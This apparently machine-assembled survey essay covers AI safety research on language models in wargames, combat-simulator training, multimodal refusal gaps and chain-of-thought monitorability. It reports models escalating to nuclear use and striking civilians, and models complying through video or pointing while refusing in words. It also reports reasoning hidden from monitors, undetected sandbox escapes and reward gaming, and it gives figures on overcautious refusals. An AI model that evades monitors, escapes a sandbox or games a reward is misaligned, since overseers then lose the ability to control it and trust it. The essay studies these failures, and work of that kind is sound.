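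A few words of instruction can also make a large difference. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the 2024 study with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and ran each version ten times. They scored actions from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear escalation.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Added a short summary of research on escalation | not given | 8% |
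| Asked the model to weigh its goals against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Made the model's choices much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asked the model to think about de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking Mistral to think about de-escalation helped far more than giving it information about de-escalation. This suggests that the model had already learned how to calm a crisis but usually didn't apply what it had learned, so a shortage of peaceful examples probably isn't the whole explanation. But the study used one small model, and it didn't measure whether the countries achieved their other aims, so a country that conceded every dispute would have scored very well.

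Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. I'd conclude only that if fifty words of prompt can change a model's advice on using force this much, the model needs careful testing with the prompts its users will write. The question is already practical. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a US military project that uses language models to draft operational plans and test them in automated wargames.

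### Training on a combat simulator

The models in these tests had presumably read a lot about war, but the researchers didn't train them to win one. Military researchers have begun to do that. *Enhancing military decision-making through simulation-guided post-training of Large Language Models* (Becker and Rose, 2026) connects a language model to a military-grade combat simulator at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. The model writes a plan, and the simulator plays it out. The plan's tactical effectiveness determines the reward for GRPO, a training method that makes a model's above-average attempts more likely. Nobody has to write example plans or grade the model's plans by hand. In a proof of concept with limited training, the plans became significantly more feasible and tactically better.

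Most work of this kind trains smaller networks that give orders to simulated units and can't hold a conversation. *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool* (Chance, Pender and colleagues) describes Red Force Response, which the consultancy Frazer-Nash built for a British defence research project and presented at a NATO meeting. It trains an artificial enemy so that planners can see how a real one might beat them. At each step, a unit moves in one of four directions or uses a weapon. In a scenario about air strikes, the trained enemy won 91 per cent of battles, compared with 27 per cent for a human-written plan. Its tactics were risky enough that Chance and colleagues doubt a real commander would accept them.

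Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Military Decision Support*, did similar work at Airbus and the German armed forces. Their agents command companies of soldiers in a simulator called ReLeGSim and test a battle plan by trying to carry it out. The table shows what counts toward the reward in each case.

| Simulation | Raises the reward | Lowers the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Red Force Response, coastal defence | Moving (0.5), attacking an enemy unit (5), winning (100, plus 1 for every step left) | Leaving the area (10) |
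| Red Force Response, air strikes | Destroying an enemy unit (1), destroying all enemy armour (1) | Each moment that passes (a small amount) |
| ReLeGSim, first version | Getting closer to the target, capturing it, keeping one's own units alive | Moving away from the target |

RL is still hard to get working in simulators like these. *AGAMOTTO* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating tactical plans, reports that pure RL takes prohibitively long and combining it with imitation looks more promising. Imitation could also matter for safety, because an agent that imitates careful officers may pick up their caution.

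### What the reward leaves out

None of the rewards in the table has a term for civilians, the laws of war or a fight that both sides avoid. The air-strike scenario penalizes waiting, because the designers wanted decisive action. The agents also cannot offer a ceasefire. These omissions are reasonable in a tool for finding an enemy's most dangerous move, since a real enemy may ignore the law. They would be more serious in a system that advises one's own side, and Chance and colleagues suggest the tool could also be used to train a friendly force.

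A reward like this can favour the wrong behaviour even when used for its intended purpose. In the coastal scenario, a unit that attacks at each of 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points, while winning 1,000 steps sooner adds only 1,000. In theory, an agent could score more by prolonging the battle than by ending it, much as the agent in CoastRunners scored more by going in circles than by finishing the race. Limited ammunition may prevent this in practice, and the agents did win 85 per cent of their battles.

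Developers could account for civilian harm if the simulator represented civilians. Drinkall proposes measures of this harm, including how often a model attacks civilian targets and how many civilian casualties its strikes are expected to cause. In 90 simulated conflicts, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 all attacked civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The average expected civilian harm of the models' strikes rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models did this without any reward for winning battles, so a developer who adds one can't assume that the model starts out respecting the laws of war.

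Including harm in the reward means giving it a numerical weight. For example, a model's plan could be scored by the number of enemy units it destroys minus a penalty for each civilian it kills.

| Plan | Enemy units destroyed | Civilians killed | Reward, no penalty | Penalty of 0.2 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reckless | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 5 |

Training favours the reckless plan until the penalty passes 0.4 points per civilian. Somebody has to choose the penalty, and even a high one allows a model to kill civilians when the military gain is large enough. The law doesn't always allow that trade-off, because under the principle of distinction an attack aimed at civilians is illegal whatever it would achieve.

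Möbius and colleagues had a similar problem getting agents to stick to a plan. They added rewards for following the assigned route and penalties for leaving it, but even when the reward took up more than 200 lines of code, this didn't work reliably. Removing the forbidden moves from the agent's list of options worked reliably. A developer could remove attacks on hospitals in the same way, but this is much easier with a short list of moves than with a language model that can write any plan. Möbius and colleagues had earlier let agents give orders in ordinary language, and found it difficult to block invalid ones.

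A reward can also be too narrow because the simulation ends too early. If the simulation ends when one side captures a bridge, the reward can't penalise a plan that captures the bridge and starts a larger war the following week. Some games cover a longer period. *MiniHedgemony Asymmetric Reward Structures in Self Play Wargames*, a Stanford student project, turns a RAND strategy game into an RL environment where agents have to balance military readiness against modernisation over time. It treats the reward as a design choice that shapes which strategy an agent discovers.

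### An experiment on wargame training

A language model trained like Becker and Rose's could escalate a trade dispute because it can apply what it has learned in any conversation, unlike a network that can only order tanks to move. The hidden-role games that He and colleagues studied changed how a model misled people outside the games, so it's reasonable to worry that combat training might make a model more confrontational. It might also have no effect, or teach the model to recognise conflicts it can't win.

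Researchers could test this with four copies of one language model. They would leave the first unchanged and train the second to win in a combat simulator. They would train the third in the same simulator, but with a reward that also penalizes civilian harm and gives credit for ending a conflict early. The fourth would get the same amount of RL on a peaceful but equally demanding task, such as planning deliveries, to show how much of any change comes from RL in general.

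The researchers would then test all four on crises none of them had seen, using both menus and free moves, with and without assigned goals, to avoid repeating the dispute over Payne's results. They should also include non-military conflicts, such as a quarrel between neighbours or a contract negotiation. If the second copy became more aggressive only in military games, developers could avoid using it for military advice. If it also became more likely to advise people to sue their neighbours, combat training would have changed its general character.

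The tests would need to be larger than most run so far. If the original model used nuclear weapons in 20 per cent of games and the combat-trained copy in 30 per cent, researchers would need about 290 games with each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to repeat the training several times, since one unusual training run could produce a misleading result however many games the resulting model played.

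The military projects described here don't show whether wargaming makes models more likely to escalate. Becker and Rose report better plans, and the other teams report how well their agents fight. Defence ministries may have run tests that they haven't published. There is good evidence that language models often escalate in wargames where escalation helps them win, but there will be very little evidence about how training on those games would change them until someone publishes a comparison like this one.

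## Do safeguards built for words work on video and action?

If training on combat simulators or bluffing games made a model more dangerous, its developers would still have two safeguards. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and they use people or other programs to check a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. Developers built both safeguards for models that read and write text. Refusals often fail when a request involves video or pointing at objects, and a chain of thought can be misleading even in a text-only model.

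### How a picture gets into a language model

A typical vision-language model joins three networks. A vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers. A projector converts these into the kind of lists that the language model uses for words, and the language model then processes them as if they were part of the prompt. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, describe how developers usually connect the parts. They start with a language model that has already learned to refuse harmful requests. They leave it and the encoder unchanged, and train the projector on pictures with captions. Training minimises

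−log P(caption | W(E(picture)))

where E is the encoder, W is the projector and P is the probability that the language model gives to the correct caption. A second stage, on questions and answers about pictures, adjusts the other networks as well.

This objective does not address safety. It is met if the language model describes a photograph of a knife as a knife, even if the numbers for the photograph don't resemble the numbers for the word. In LLaVA, an older open model, pictures were more than 30 times as far from text as pieces of text were from each other. The language model learned to refuse harmful requests from text, so a request that arrives partly as a picture may fall outside the region where it learned to refuse. Yang and colleagues cite tests in which adding even a blank picture led some models to answer a written request they would otherwise have refused.

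The team compared five older open models and found that those with a bigger gap between pictures and text tended to give harmful answers more often, with a correlation of 0.71. This is weak evidence, because five unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least this strong nearly one time in five. In a more convincing experiment, they added a penalty to the projector's training for the average squared distance between a picture and its caption. Harmful answers fell by up to 16.3 per cent, with no loss in general ability. The added training contained no examples of refusals, so the improvement probably came from bringing pictures closer to the text that the existing refusals covered.

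### Harmful footage and harmless questions

Video adds another difficulty, because the harmful part of a request may be entirely in the footage. In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,020 harmful videos. Each video came with a harmful and a harmless question on the same subject, and the team asked both with and without the video. Another model labelled each answer as harmful, safe or a refusal. These are the averages for the six models.

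| What the model received | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question only | 14% | 77% |
| Harmless question only | 12% | 41% |
| Harmful video and harmful question | 36% | 53% |
| Harmful video and harmless question | 48% | 14% |

Adding a video to a harmful question without changing its words cut refusals from 77 to 53 per cent. Refusals fell much further when the question was harmless, and five of the six models gave more harmful answers in this condition than in any other.

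The models could usually see what was wrong with the videos. In a sample of 300, they identified the harmful intent at least partly in 90 per cent of cases. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked inside the networks to find out why recognising harm didn't lead to a refusal. Using separate examples, they averaged a network's internal numbers when it refused, did the same for its other responses, and subtracted one average from the other. This gives a *refusal direction*,

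w = (μ<sub>refused</sub> − μ<sub>other</sub>) / ‖μ<sub>refused</sub> − μ<sub>other</sub>‖

where the μs are the two averages and the double bars stand for length. A request's refusal score is h · w, where h is the network's internal state just before it answers. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.

Suppose the internal state has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 3) for refusals and (0, 0) for everything else. The difference has a length of 5, so w is (0.8, 0.6). A harmful request in writing, at (5, 5), scores 4 + 3 = 7. The same content in a video, at (5, 0), scores 4. If the model tends to refuse when the score is above 5, it will refuse the written request and answer the video one, even though the video moved its internal state part of the way towards refusing.

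Most of the real models behaved roughly like this. In MiniCPM-o-4.5, the average score was −8 for a harmless question alone, 11 for a harmless question with a harmful video, and 42 for a harmful question alone. In the two Qwen models, scores were slightly lower for a harmless question with a harmful video than for a harmless question alone.

It is sometimes right for a model to describe a harmful video, for example when a content moderator needs to know what a violent clip shows. Such descriptions could be labelled safe, and 37 per cent of answers to harmless questions about harmful videos were. But the model that assigned the labels was given only the text of each answer, not the video or the question, so some labels may be wrong.

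Zhang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told each model to describe the visual evidence in words and consider it together with the question before deciding whether to answer. Harmful answers fell from 48 to 0.8 per cent. That fits the explanation above, since a written description puts the harmful content into a form that the refusal training covers. However, every video in this test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect result. InternVideo2.5 came close, refusing 99 per cent of the time. Qwen2.5-VL refused only 37 per cent of the time and gave safe answers in nearly all the other cases, which would be more useful to the moderator.

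### Refusing in words, complying with coordinates

Refusals can also fail when only the form of the answer changes. Many models can mark an object in a picture with a point or a box. Other software may then click on that spot, or a robot may reach for it. To test this, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues built 15,401 pairs of harmful requests (*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The requests in each pair share a picture and a question, but one asks for the answer in words and the other asks the model to mark it in the picture. A model might refuse to name the object most likely to injure a bystander, but draw a box around it when asked to mark it.

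| Kind of request | Refusals in words | Refusals when pointing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | 62.9% | 19.4% |
| Stereotypes about people | 75.9% | 16.7% |
| Robot safety | 43.8% | 12.7% |

These are averages for five models, and every model refused less often when pointing, on all three kinds of request. Even the safest of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, refused 86 per cent of the robot-safety requests in words but only 40 per cent when pointing.

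Prompts helped less here than they did with video. Shayegani and colleagues told four of the models to refuse dangerous requests and gave them a set of meaningless coordinates to use as a refusal. On robot safety, Claude's refusal rate when pointing rose to 73 per cent, but none of the other three models exceeded 24 per cent.

Training worked much better. The team trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on at most a few hundred refusals, mixed with harmless requests and ordinary pointing practice. On direct harm, refusals when pointing rose from 9.7 to 96.5 per cent. The robot-safety result is a better test of whether the training generalises, because the training included no robot-safety examples. Refusals of those requests rose from 8 to 113 out of 164, or from 4.9 to 68.9 per cent. The original model had refused only 45.7 per cent of the same requests when answering in words. After training,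 the model refused 97 per cent of pointing requests that would harm a person, but only 59 per cent of those that would damage the robot and 64 per cent of those that would damage property.

The team then varied the form of the refusals in the training data. The last column below comes from MOSSBench, which tests whether models are oversensitive to safe questions.

| Refusals in the training data | Robot safety, pointing | Robot safety, words | Harmless questions refused |
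|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.9% | 45.7% | 15.3% |
| Words only | 3.0% | 63.4% | 27.3% |
| Pointing only | 71.3% | 84.8% | 55.0% |
| Both | 68.9% | 79.9% | 24.7% |

Teaching a model to refuse in pointing tasks carried over to words, but teaching it to refuse in words didn't carry over to pointing at all. The words-only version had fewer refusals to learn from, 20 compared with 100, but those 20 were enough to improve its answers in words. It was also still trained on ordinary pointing tasks, where the right answer was always a set of coordinates, and this may have taught it to give coordinates whenever asked.

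Training a chatbot to press keys in a game or move a robot could cause the same problem. If the gameplay or robot recordings contain only examples of carrying out instructions, the model may still refuse harmful requests in conversation but not when it is controlling the game or robot.

### The cost in harmless requests

A model can refuse every harmful request by refusing everything. When Shayegani and colleagues left the harmless examples out of the training data, their model refused at least 99.8 per cent of harmful pointing requests, but it also refused every harmless one in the test on stereotypes. Training on the full mixture, which included harmless examples, raised refusals of harmless questions on MOSSBench from 15.3 to 24.7 per cent. The team regards this increase as modest, citing two earlier methods of safety training that raised the figure for a closely related model from 21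 per cent to 64 per cent in one case and 95 per cent in the other.

On the team's own tests of harmless pointing requests, refusals rose by 1 to 2.7 percentage points, but even a small increase matters because most requests are harmless. Suppose a robot company receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. If refusals of harmful requests rise by 64 points, as on the robot-safety test, and refusals of harmless ones rise by 1 to 2.7 points, the model will turn down 64 more harmful requests and about 1,000 to 2,700 more harmless ones. That could be worthwhile if carrying out the 64 harmful requests would have injured people, but customers would probably complain.

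General instructions to be careful can reduce a model's usefulness much more. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three models ordinary questions about pictures, then repeated them with an instruction to decline if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B answered essentially every question without the instruction, but declined 28 to 56 per cent with it, depending on the test. (The published table lists these figures as 0.28 and 0.56 under a percentage heading, but they appear to be proportions, since 0.28 per cent of 2,000 questions is not a whole number.) LLaVA declined no more than 13 per cent.

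The instruction concerned guessing rather than harm, so these figures don't measure what models lose by refusing dangerous requests. They show that a refusal is poor evidence that a model can't get the answer from the picture. When Gupta and Chakraborty suppressed the internal pattern associated with declining, the models went back to giving answers based on the picture. These models had declined despite recognising harmless content, whereas those in *V-DEAL* answered even when they recognised that footage was harmful. In both cases, whether the models refused depended more on the wording of the prompt than on what they recognised.

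### Robots that act on a request

Neither Zhang's team nor Shayegani's tested a network that outputs motor commands. The closest evidence comes from language models that act through software. Shayegani and colleagues cite one study in which models trained to refuse became more compliant when they controlled a web browser. In another study they cite, models made forbidden tool calls while refusing in their written replies.

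How well refusals work on a robot probably depends on whether it plans in words. SayCan's language model did, so refusals learned from text could at least apply to its plan. RT-2 instead produces movements directly, and V-JEPA 2 plans towards a goal photograph, with no training in which goals to reject. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers, lists *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, as a way to make a robot's planner carry out prohibited actions. Refusals also don't help when the request is innocent but the robot misreads the scene. In one of the review's examples, a small disturbance to a camera's input causes a self-driving car to misinterpret a stop sign.

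Developers could teach a robot the equivalent of Shayegani's meaningless coordinates, such as a command to stay still. But stopping can be dangerous for a car in the fast lane of a motorway or a robot holding a pan of hot oil. The training examples would have to show how to stop safely in each situation, as well as when. A fixed limit outside the network, such as a maximum speed near people, doesn't depend on the network recognising a harmful request. Similarly, in Möbius and colleagues' combat simulator, removing forbidden moves worked but penalising them didn't.

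### Reading a plan

A model's written reasoning can show that a request should be refused even when the model complies. Shayegani's team also tested VisionReasoner-7B, which writes out its reasoning before it marks a picture. In the test on stereotypes, the reasoning supported refusing 64.5 per cent of the pointing requests, but the model marked somebody in response to more than 99 per cent of them. A program that compared the reasoning with the answer could have blocked most of these responses.

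The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

A system like V-JEPA 2 has no written reasoning to check, but people can still inspect part of its plan. They can see the goal photograph, the direction the arm is about to move, and the score that made this movement the best option. The predicted result is represented as numbers, though, and people can't tell from them whether the model predicts that the arm will knock over a glass on the way.

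Tran calls designs of this kind, known as JEPA, opaque partly because they discard details irrelevant to the training objective. If reflections on the floor seldom helped the encoder predict the hidden parts of a video, it may leave them out, and nobody inspecting the numbers afterwards can tell that the floor was wet.

Nabla, a company that makes AI for clinics, has partnered with Yann LeCun's AMI Labs to build medical systems on world models. According to Tran, Nabla argues that these systems reason over an explicit internal state that people can trace, which would leave a clear audit trail and could help regulators approve more autonomous tools. Nabla has a commercial interest in this argument, and Tran describes the medical uses as a long-term aspiration.

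Tran and Nabla may both be right, because tracing a decision is different from understanding it. A hospital could store every internal state, rerun the decision and find the exact prediction that made the system choose one treatment over another. A chain of thought doesn't offer that, because the text may leave out whatever determined the answer. But a doctor couldn't tell from the stored numbers that the system had mistaken a shadow on a scan for a tumour.

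Researchers can recover some of the meaning of the model's internal numbers by training a small extra network on them. Assran and colleagues did this to predict what people in kitchens would do next. A robot company could use the same method to detect whether a person is within reach of a robot's arm. Such a detector only covers dangers that somebody thought to look for, and it fails if the encoder has discarded the relevant detail.

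If a world model instead generates video of what it predicts will happen, a supervisor who sees the arm hit the glass can stop the robot before it moves. Tran warns that more realistic pictures may make physics mistakes harder to notice. The video also doesn't show why the model selected that outcome over another.

Developers can monitor a system's predictions only if it generates them when it acts. Dreamer 4's finished policy, for example, chooses each action without predicting the result. To check its plans, a developer would have to run the world model alongside the policy. This takes more computing power, and the resulting predictions may have played no part in the policy's choice.

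### Reasoning that models don't write down

Language models have an advantage over these systems only if their written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. In 2025, Anthropic gave models test questions with hints about the answer and examined the cases where the hint changed a model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent, according to a Brazilian news report, Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). A person reading the reasoning would therefore usually have missed the hint's influence on the answer.

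*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work. The last, that the monitor catches the harm, can fail because the monitor is too weak or because it colludes with the model it is checking. Needing all five makes the method fragile. If each condition held 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59 per cent of the time.

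In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

AISI tested how hard a mathematical problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best of the models tested earlier had managed only 6-minute problems. A model that can do that much work silently could plan something fairly complicated without leaving a written trace, though this doesn't mean that Astra hides its reasoning in normal use.

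Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which treated this limitation as reassuring for safety. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at omitting specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that the test covered only explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models omit content unprompted.

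If written reasoning becomes less reliable, developers can still monitor what a model does, but this can also fail. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of test runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

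In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that silent reasoning improves as a model's *perplexity* falls after pretraining. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. RL and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. Wang and colleagues call silent reasoning ability and this control imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. If they are right, a developer can't keep a model's reasoning legible just by training it on text, because getting better at predicting text also helps the model reason silently.

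*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that a reward that fails to capture what the designers want can make a model's written reasoning less useful to a monitor. It also lists other possible causes, such as accidentally letting the grader see that reasoning. A game with a faulty score could therefore teach a model to cheat and make the cheating harder to spot in its reasoning, even if the game were entirely in text.

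The change has already caused a public dispute. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

Some new designs would move more of the computation to where a monitor can't read it. A *looped* language model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes each token, so it can compute more without writing more. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared models at different numbers of loops on eight tasks, and on most tasks they wrote about the same amount regardless of the number. A monitor therefore can't tell from the length of a chain of thought how much of the reasoning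 it is missing.

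## What happens when the simulated world is wrong?

A robot's predictions might be wrong even if people could read every one of them. A policy trained in a simulated world learns that world's rules, including its mistakes, and then applies them on real roads and in real kitchens. These mistakes cause a large part of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy performs in simulation and in reality.

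Mistakes are easier to find in an ordinary simulator than in a learned world model. In an ordinary simulator, an engineer can look up the number that sets how slippery a wet road is. Nobody enters that number in a world model, so the only way to find out what the network has learned about wet roads is to test it. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a physics simulator may come with stated conditions under which it is valid, while a learned simulator's validity depends on what its data happened to cover.

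Some mistakes come from incorrectly recorded data. Suppose a self-driving car's software chooses to keep driving, but a safety driver brakes and the car stops. If the log pairs the software's choice with the result of the driver's braking, a world model trained on it will learn that choosing to keep driving makes the car stop. Wang and colleagues warn about records like this, though the experiment they cite measured the effect on a policy, not a world model.

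### How small errors grow

A world model predicts a long sequence by using each prediction as the starting point for the next. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that n steps contain no error is 0.99<sup>n</sup>. For 100 steps, that is about 37 per cent. Genie 3 draws 24 frames per second, or 1,440 per minute. To have a 50 per cent chance of completing a minute without an error, it would need to get each frame right about 99.95 per cent of the time.

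Real errors are rarely all-or-nothing, and they aren't independent. It often matters more whether a small error shrinks or grows. Suppose each step adds a new error of 1 millimetre to an object's predicted position and multiplies the existing error by L. After n steps the total is

1 + L + L<sup>2</sup> + … + L<sup>n−1</sup> millimetres

The values of L below are only illustrations.

| Situation | L | Error after 10 steps | Error after 100 steps |
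|---|---|---|---|
| A marble settling at the bottom of a bowl | 0.9 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm |
| A puck sliding across ice | 1 | 10 mm | 100 mm |
| A ball rolling along the top of a ridge | 1.05 | 12.6 mm | 2.6 m |

After 10 steps the three predictions look about equally good, so a short test would not reveal that one of them soon becomes useless. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* says the problem is especially bad where objects touch, because the outcome can change abruptly. A gripper that closes a few millimetres too far to the left may miss the cup.

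Developers can limit the damage by having the model predict only a short way ahead before it gets a new observation of the real world, as V-JEPA 2 does after every movement. But short predictions can miss later consequences. For example, a two-second forecast of a car entering a bend may end before the car leaves the road.

### Why training finds the errors

Training a policy for reward steers it towards the simulator's errors, because training favours actions with a high predicted reward, and some actions score highly only because the simulator overstates their reward. For example, a robot that can carry a tray across a kitchen by four routes may learn to take a worse route because the simulator overstates its reward.

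| Route | Real value | Simulator's error | Value in the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round the counter | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Past the oven | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Between the chairs | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| Across the wet floor | 4 | +4 | 8 |

The simulator's errors add up to zero, so on average it rates the routes neither too high nor too low. But the robot learns to cross the wet floor, which in reality is the worst of the four routes.

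The problem gets worse as the robot considers more options. If every option is equally good and the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the top-rated option is overrated by an average of about 1.5 points when there are 10 options, 2.5 when there are 100, and 3.2 when there are 1,000. A more thorough search therefore needs a more accurate simulator. The roadmap cites earlier research that called this problem "hallucinating value".

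A policy can exploit errors in a simulated world even when its reward is exactly what the designers want. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the game worked as its programmers intended, but the score was a poor measure of racing.

One remedy is to train several world models and lower the score of any action whose outcome they disagree about. If the wet floor loses 3 points for disagreement and each of the other routes loses half a point, the wet floor drops to 5, the route round the counter drops to 6.5, and the robot takes the best route. This works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. If every recording came from a dry kitchen, they might all confidently predict that the floor is safe. Wang and colleagues cite research in which estimates of a model's uncertainty were unreliable enough to harm performance.

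### When the test has the same mistake

If developers use the same world model for training and testing, the test contains the same mistake and can miss a false lesson that they would normally expect testing to catch. Zhang and colleagues at Stanford give the example of a world model that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car that trains in it may learn to drive too fast and still get a good score.

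Some basic physics shows how badly this could go. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of

v<sup>2</sup> / (2μg)

to stop, where g is the strength of gravity and μ measures the tyres' grip. Suppose the real grip on a wet road is 0.4, but the world model behaves as if it were 0.7, a reasonable figure for a dry road. The car can see 40 metres ahead, and its reward favours speed as long as it never hits anything. In the world model the fastest safe speed is about 84 kilometres per hour, so that is what the car learns. On the real road it would need 70 metres to stop from that speed, and it would hit an obstacle 40 metres away at about 55 kilometres per hour. The simulated test would report no collisions at all.

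A second simulator helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two simulators each miss 10 per cent of hazards independently, only 1 per cent get past both. If both learned from the same dry-weather footage, they could miss the same hazards, and the figure could be as high as 10 per cent.

Another approach is *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulated conditions so that the policy can't rely on any one of them. If the grip varied from 0.3 to 0.8 between practice drives, the car might learn to judge the road surface and adjust. If it couldn't judge the surface, it would have to drive at about 55 kilometres per hour everywhere, which is slow for a dry road. Developers can also measure the real grip and correct the simulator, or let the system keep adjusting after release. However, randomisation only covers conditions that somebody thought to vary, and adjusting after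 release means the first mistakes happen on real roads.

### How wrong are current models?

Some of the best measurements come from video generators, many of which work similarly to the world models that produce pictures. For *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 small experiments, such as toppling a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They gave eight models the beginning of each scene and had them generate the next five seconds. Their Physics-IQ score compares the generated video with the real footage, mostly by where, when and how much things moved. A score of 100 means the two match as closely as two real recordings of the same experiment.

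The best model had a physics score of 29.5. OpenAI's Sora had the lowest, 10.0, although it produced the most realistic videos. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6 per cent of the time with Sora, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In a video by another model, Runway Gen 3, a burning match is lowered into a glass of water and, instead of going out, lights a candle that has appeared from nowhere.

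Motamed and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between realism and physical accuracy, but with only eight models, they could have missed a fairly strong one. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which isn't a mistake about physics. The safer conclusion is that a realistic video is poor evidence of correct physics.

In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the benchmark itself and found that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear or incorrect descriptions, and 59 contained movement unrelated to the experiment. They corrected these problems and changed the scoring, then tested six newer models.

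| Model | Corrected score (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 |
| P-Video | 25.3 |

These scores aren't comparable with the 29.5 from 2025. On the original version of the test, the best score for a model that starts from a single picture rose from 22.8 in the first study to 42.8 in the second, which Sora 2 achieved in October 2025. The models are still a long way from matching real footage, though the test penalises plausible outcomes that differ from the one the cameras recorded. Only Cosmos3-Nano belongs to a family that its developer, Nvidia, intends for training robots.

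Sora 2 shows the risk of approving a simulator once and then relying on it. Its score on the original test fell from 42.8 shortly after its release to 13.5 in December and 12.7 the following April. The first two figures come from single runs, and Rädsch and colleagues don't explain the drop. Better prompts raised the April score to 25.3, partly by reducing unwanted camera movement. Still, a company that checked the model in October would have been using a much worse one under the same name by December.

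*The Safety Challenge of World Models for Embodied AI Agents* (2025) looked at mistakes in generated driving and robotics scenes. In one street scene, a blue car suddenly appears from the back of a truck. In another, a car changes direction abruptly and the traffic lights float in the air. Six scene generators had average scores between 2.3 and 2.7 out of 4 on criteria such as visual quality, consistency over time and physics. Other AI models gave most of these scores, and human judgement is more reliable, according to the review. All the generators date from 2025 or earlier.

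The review also tested systems that control robots. Octo, the imitation-trained model that V-JEPA 2 outperformed, put the right object in the right place in 16 per cent of familiar tasks and in none of the tasks with new instructions. RoboGen, which generates its own practice tasks, broke the review's physical safety rules, which cover collisions, in 5 of the 11 tasks that people checked. Its overall plans took account of fragile objects such as laptops, but its rewards measured only how far an object was from its target position. A robot could therefore get the full reward even if it put a laptop down much too hard.

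### Corrupted training worlds

The mistakes so far are accidental, but an attacker could also introduce them on purpose. *When World Models Dream Wrong* (2026) tested this by adding 800 corrupted frames of generated video to the training data of a system that detects objects around a car. The system's average precision was 1.1 points lower with one video generator and 1.3 points lower with another than when clean generated video was added, although the corrupted video looked about as good.

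In a planning test, corrupted video increased the average distance between the planned path and the real one by 13.8 per cent. The collision rate rose from 0.15 to 0.19 per cent, a relative increase of about 27 per cent but only 4 extra collisions in every 10,000 planned paths. Detecting a difference that small reliably would take more than 150,000 paths in each set, if the two sets were independent. The collisions were calculated by comparing the planned paths with recorded traffic, so no car drove any of these paths.

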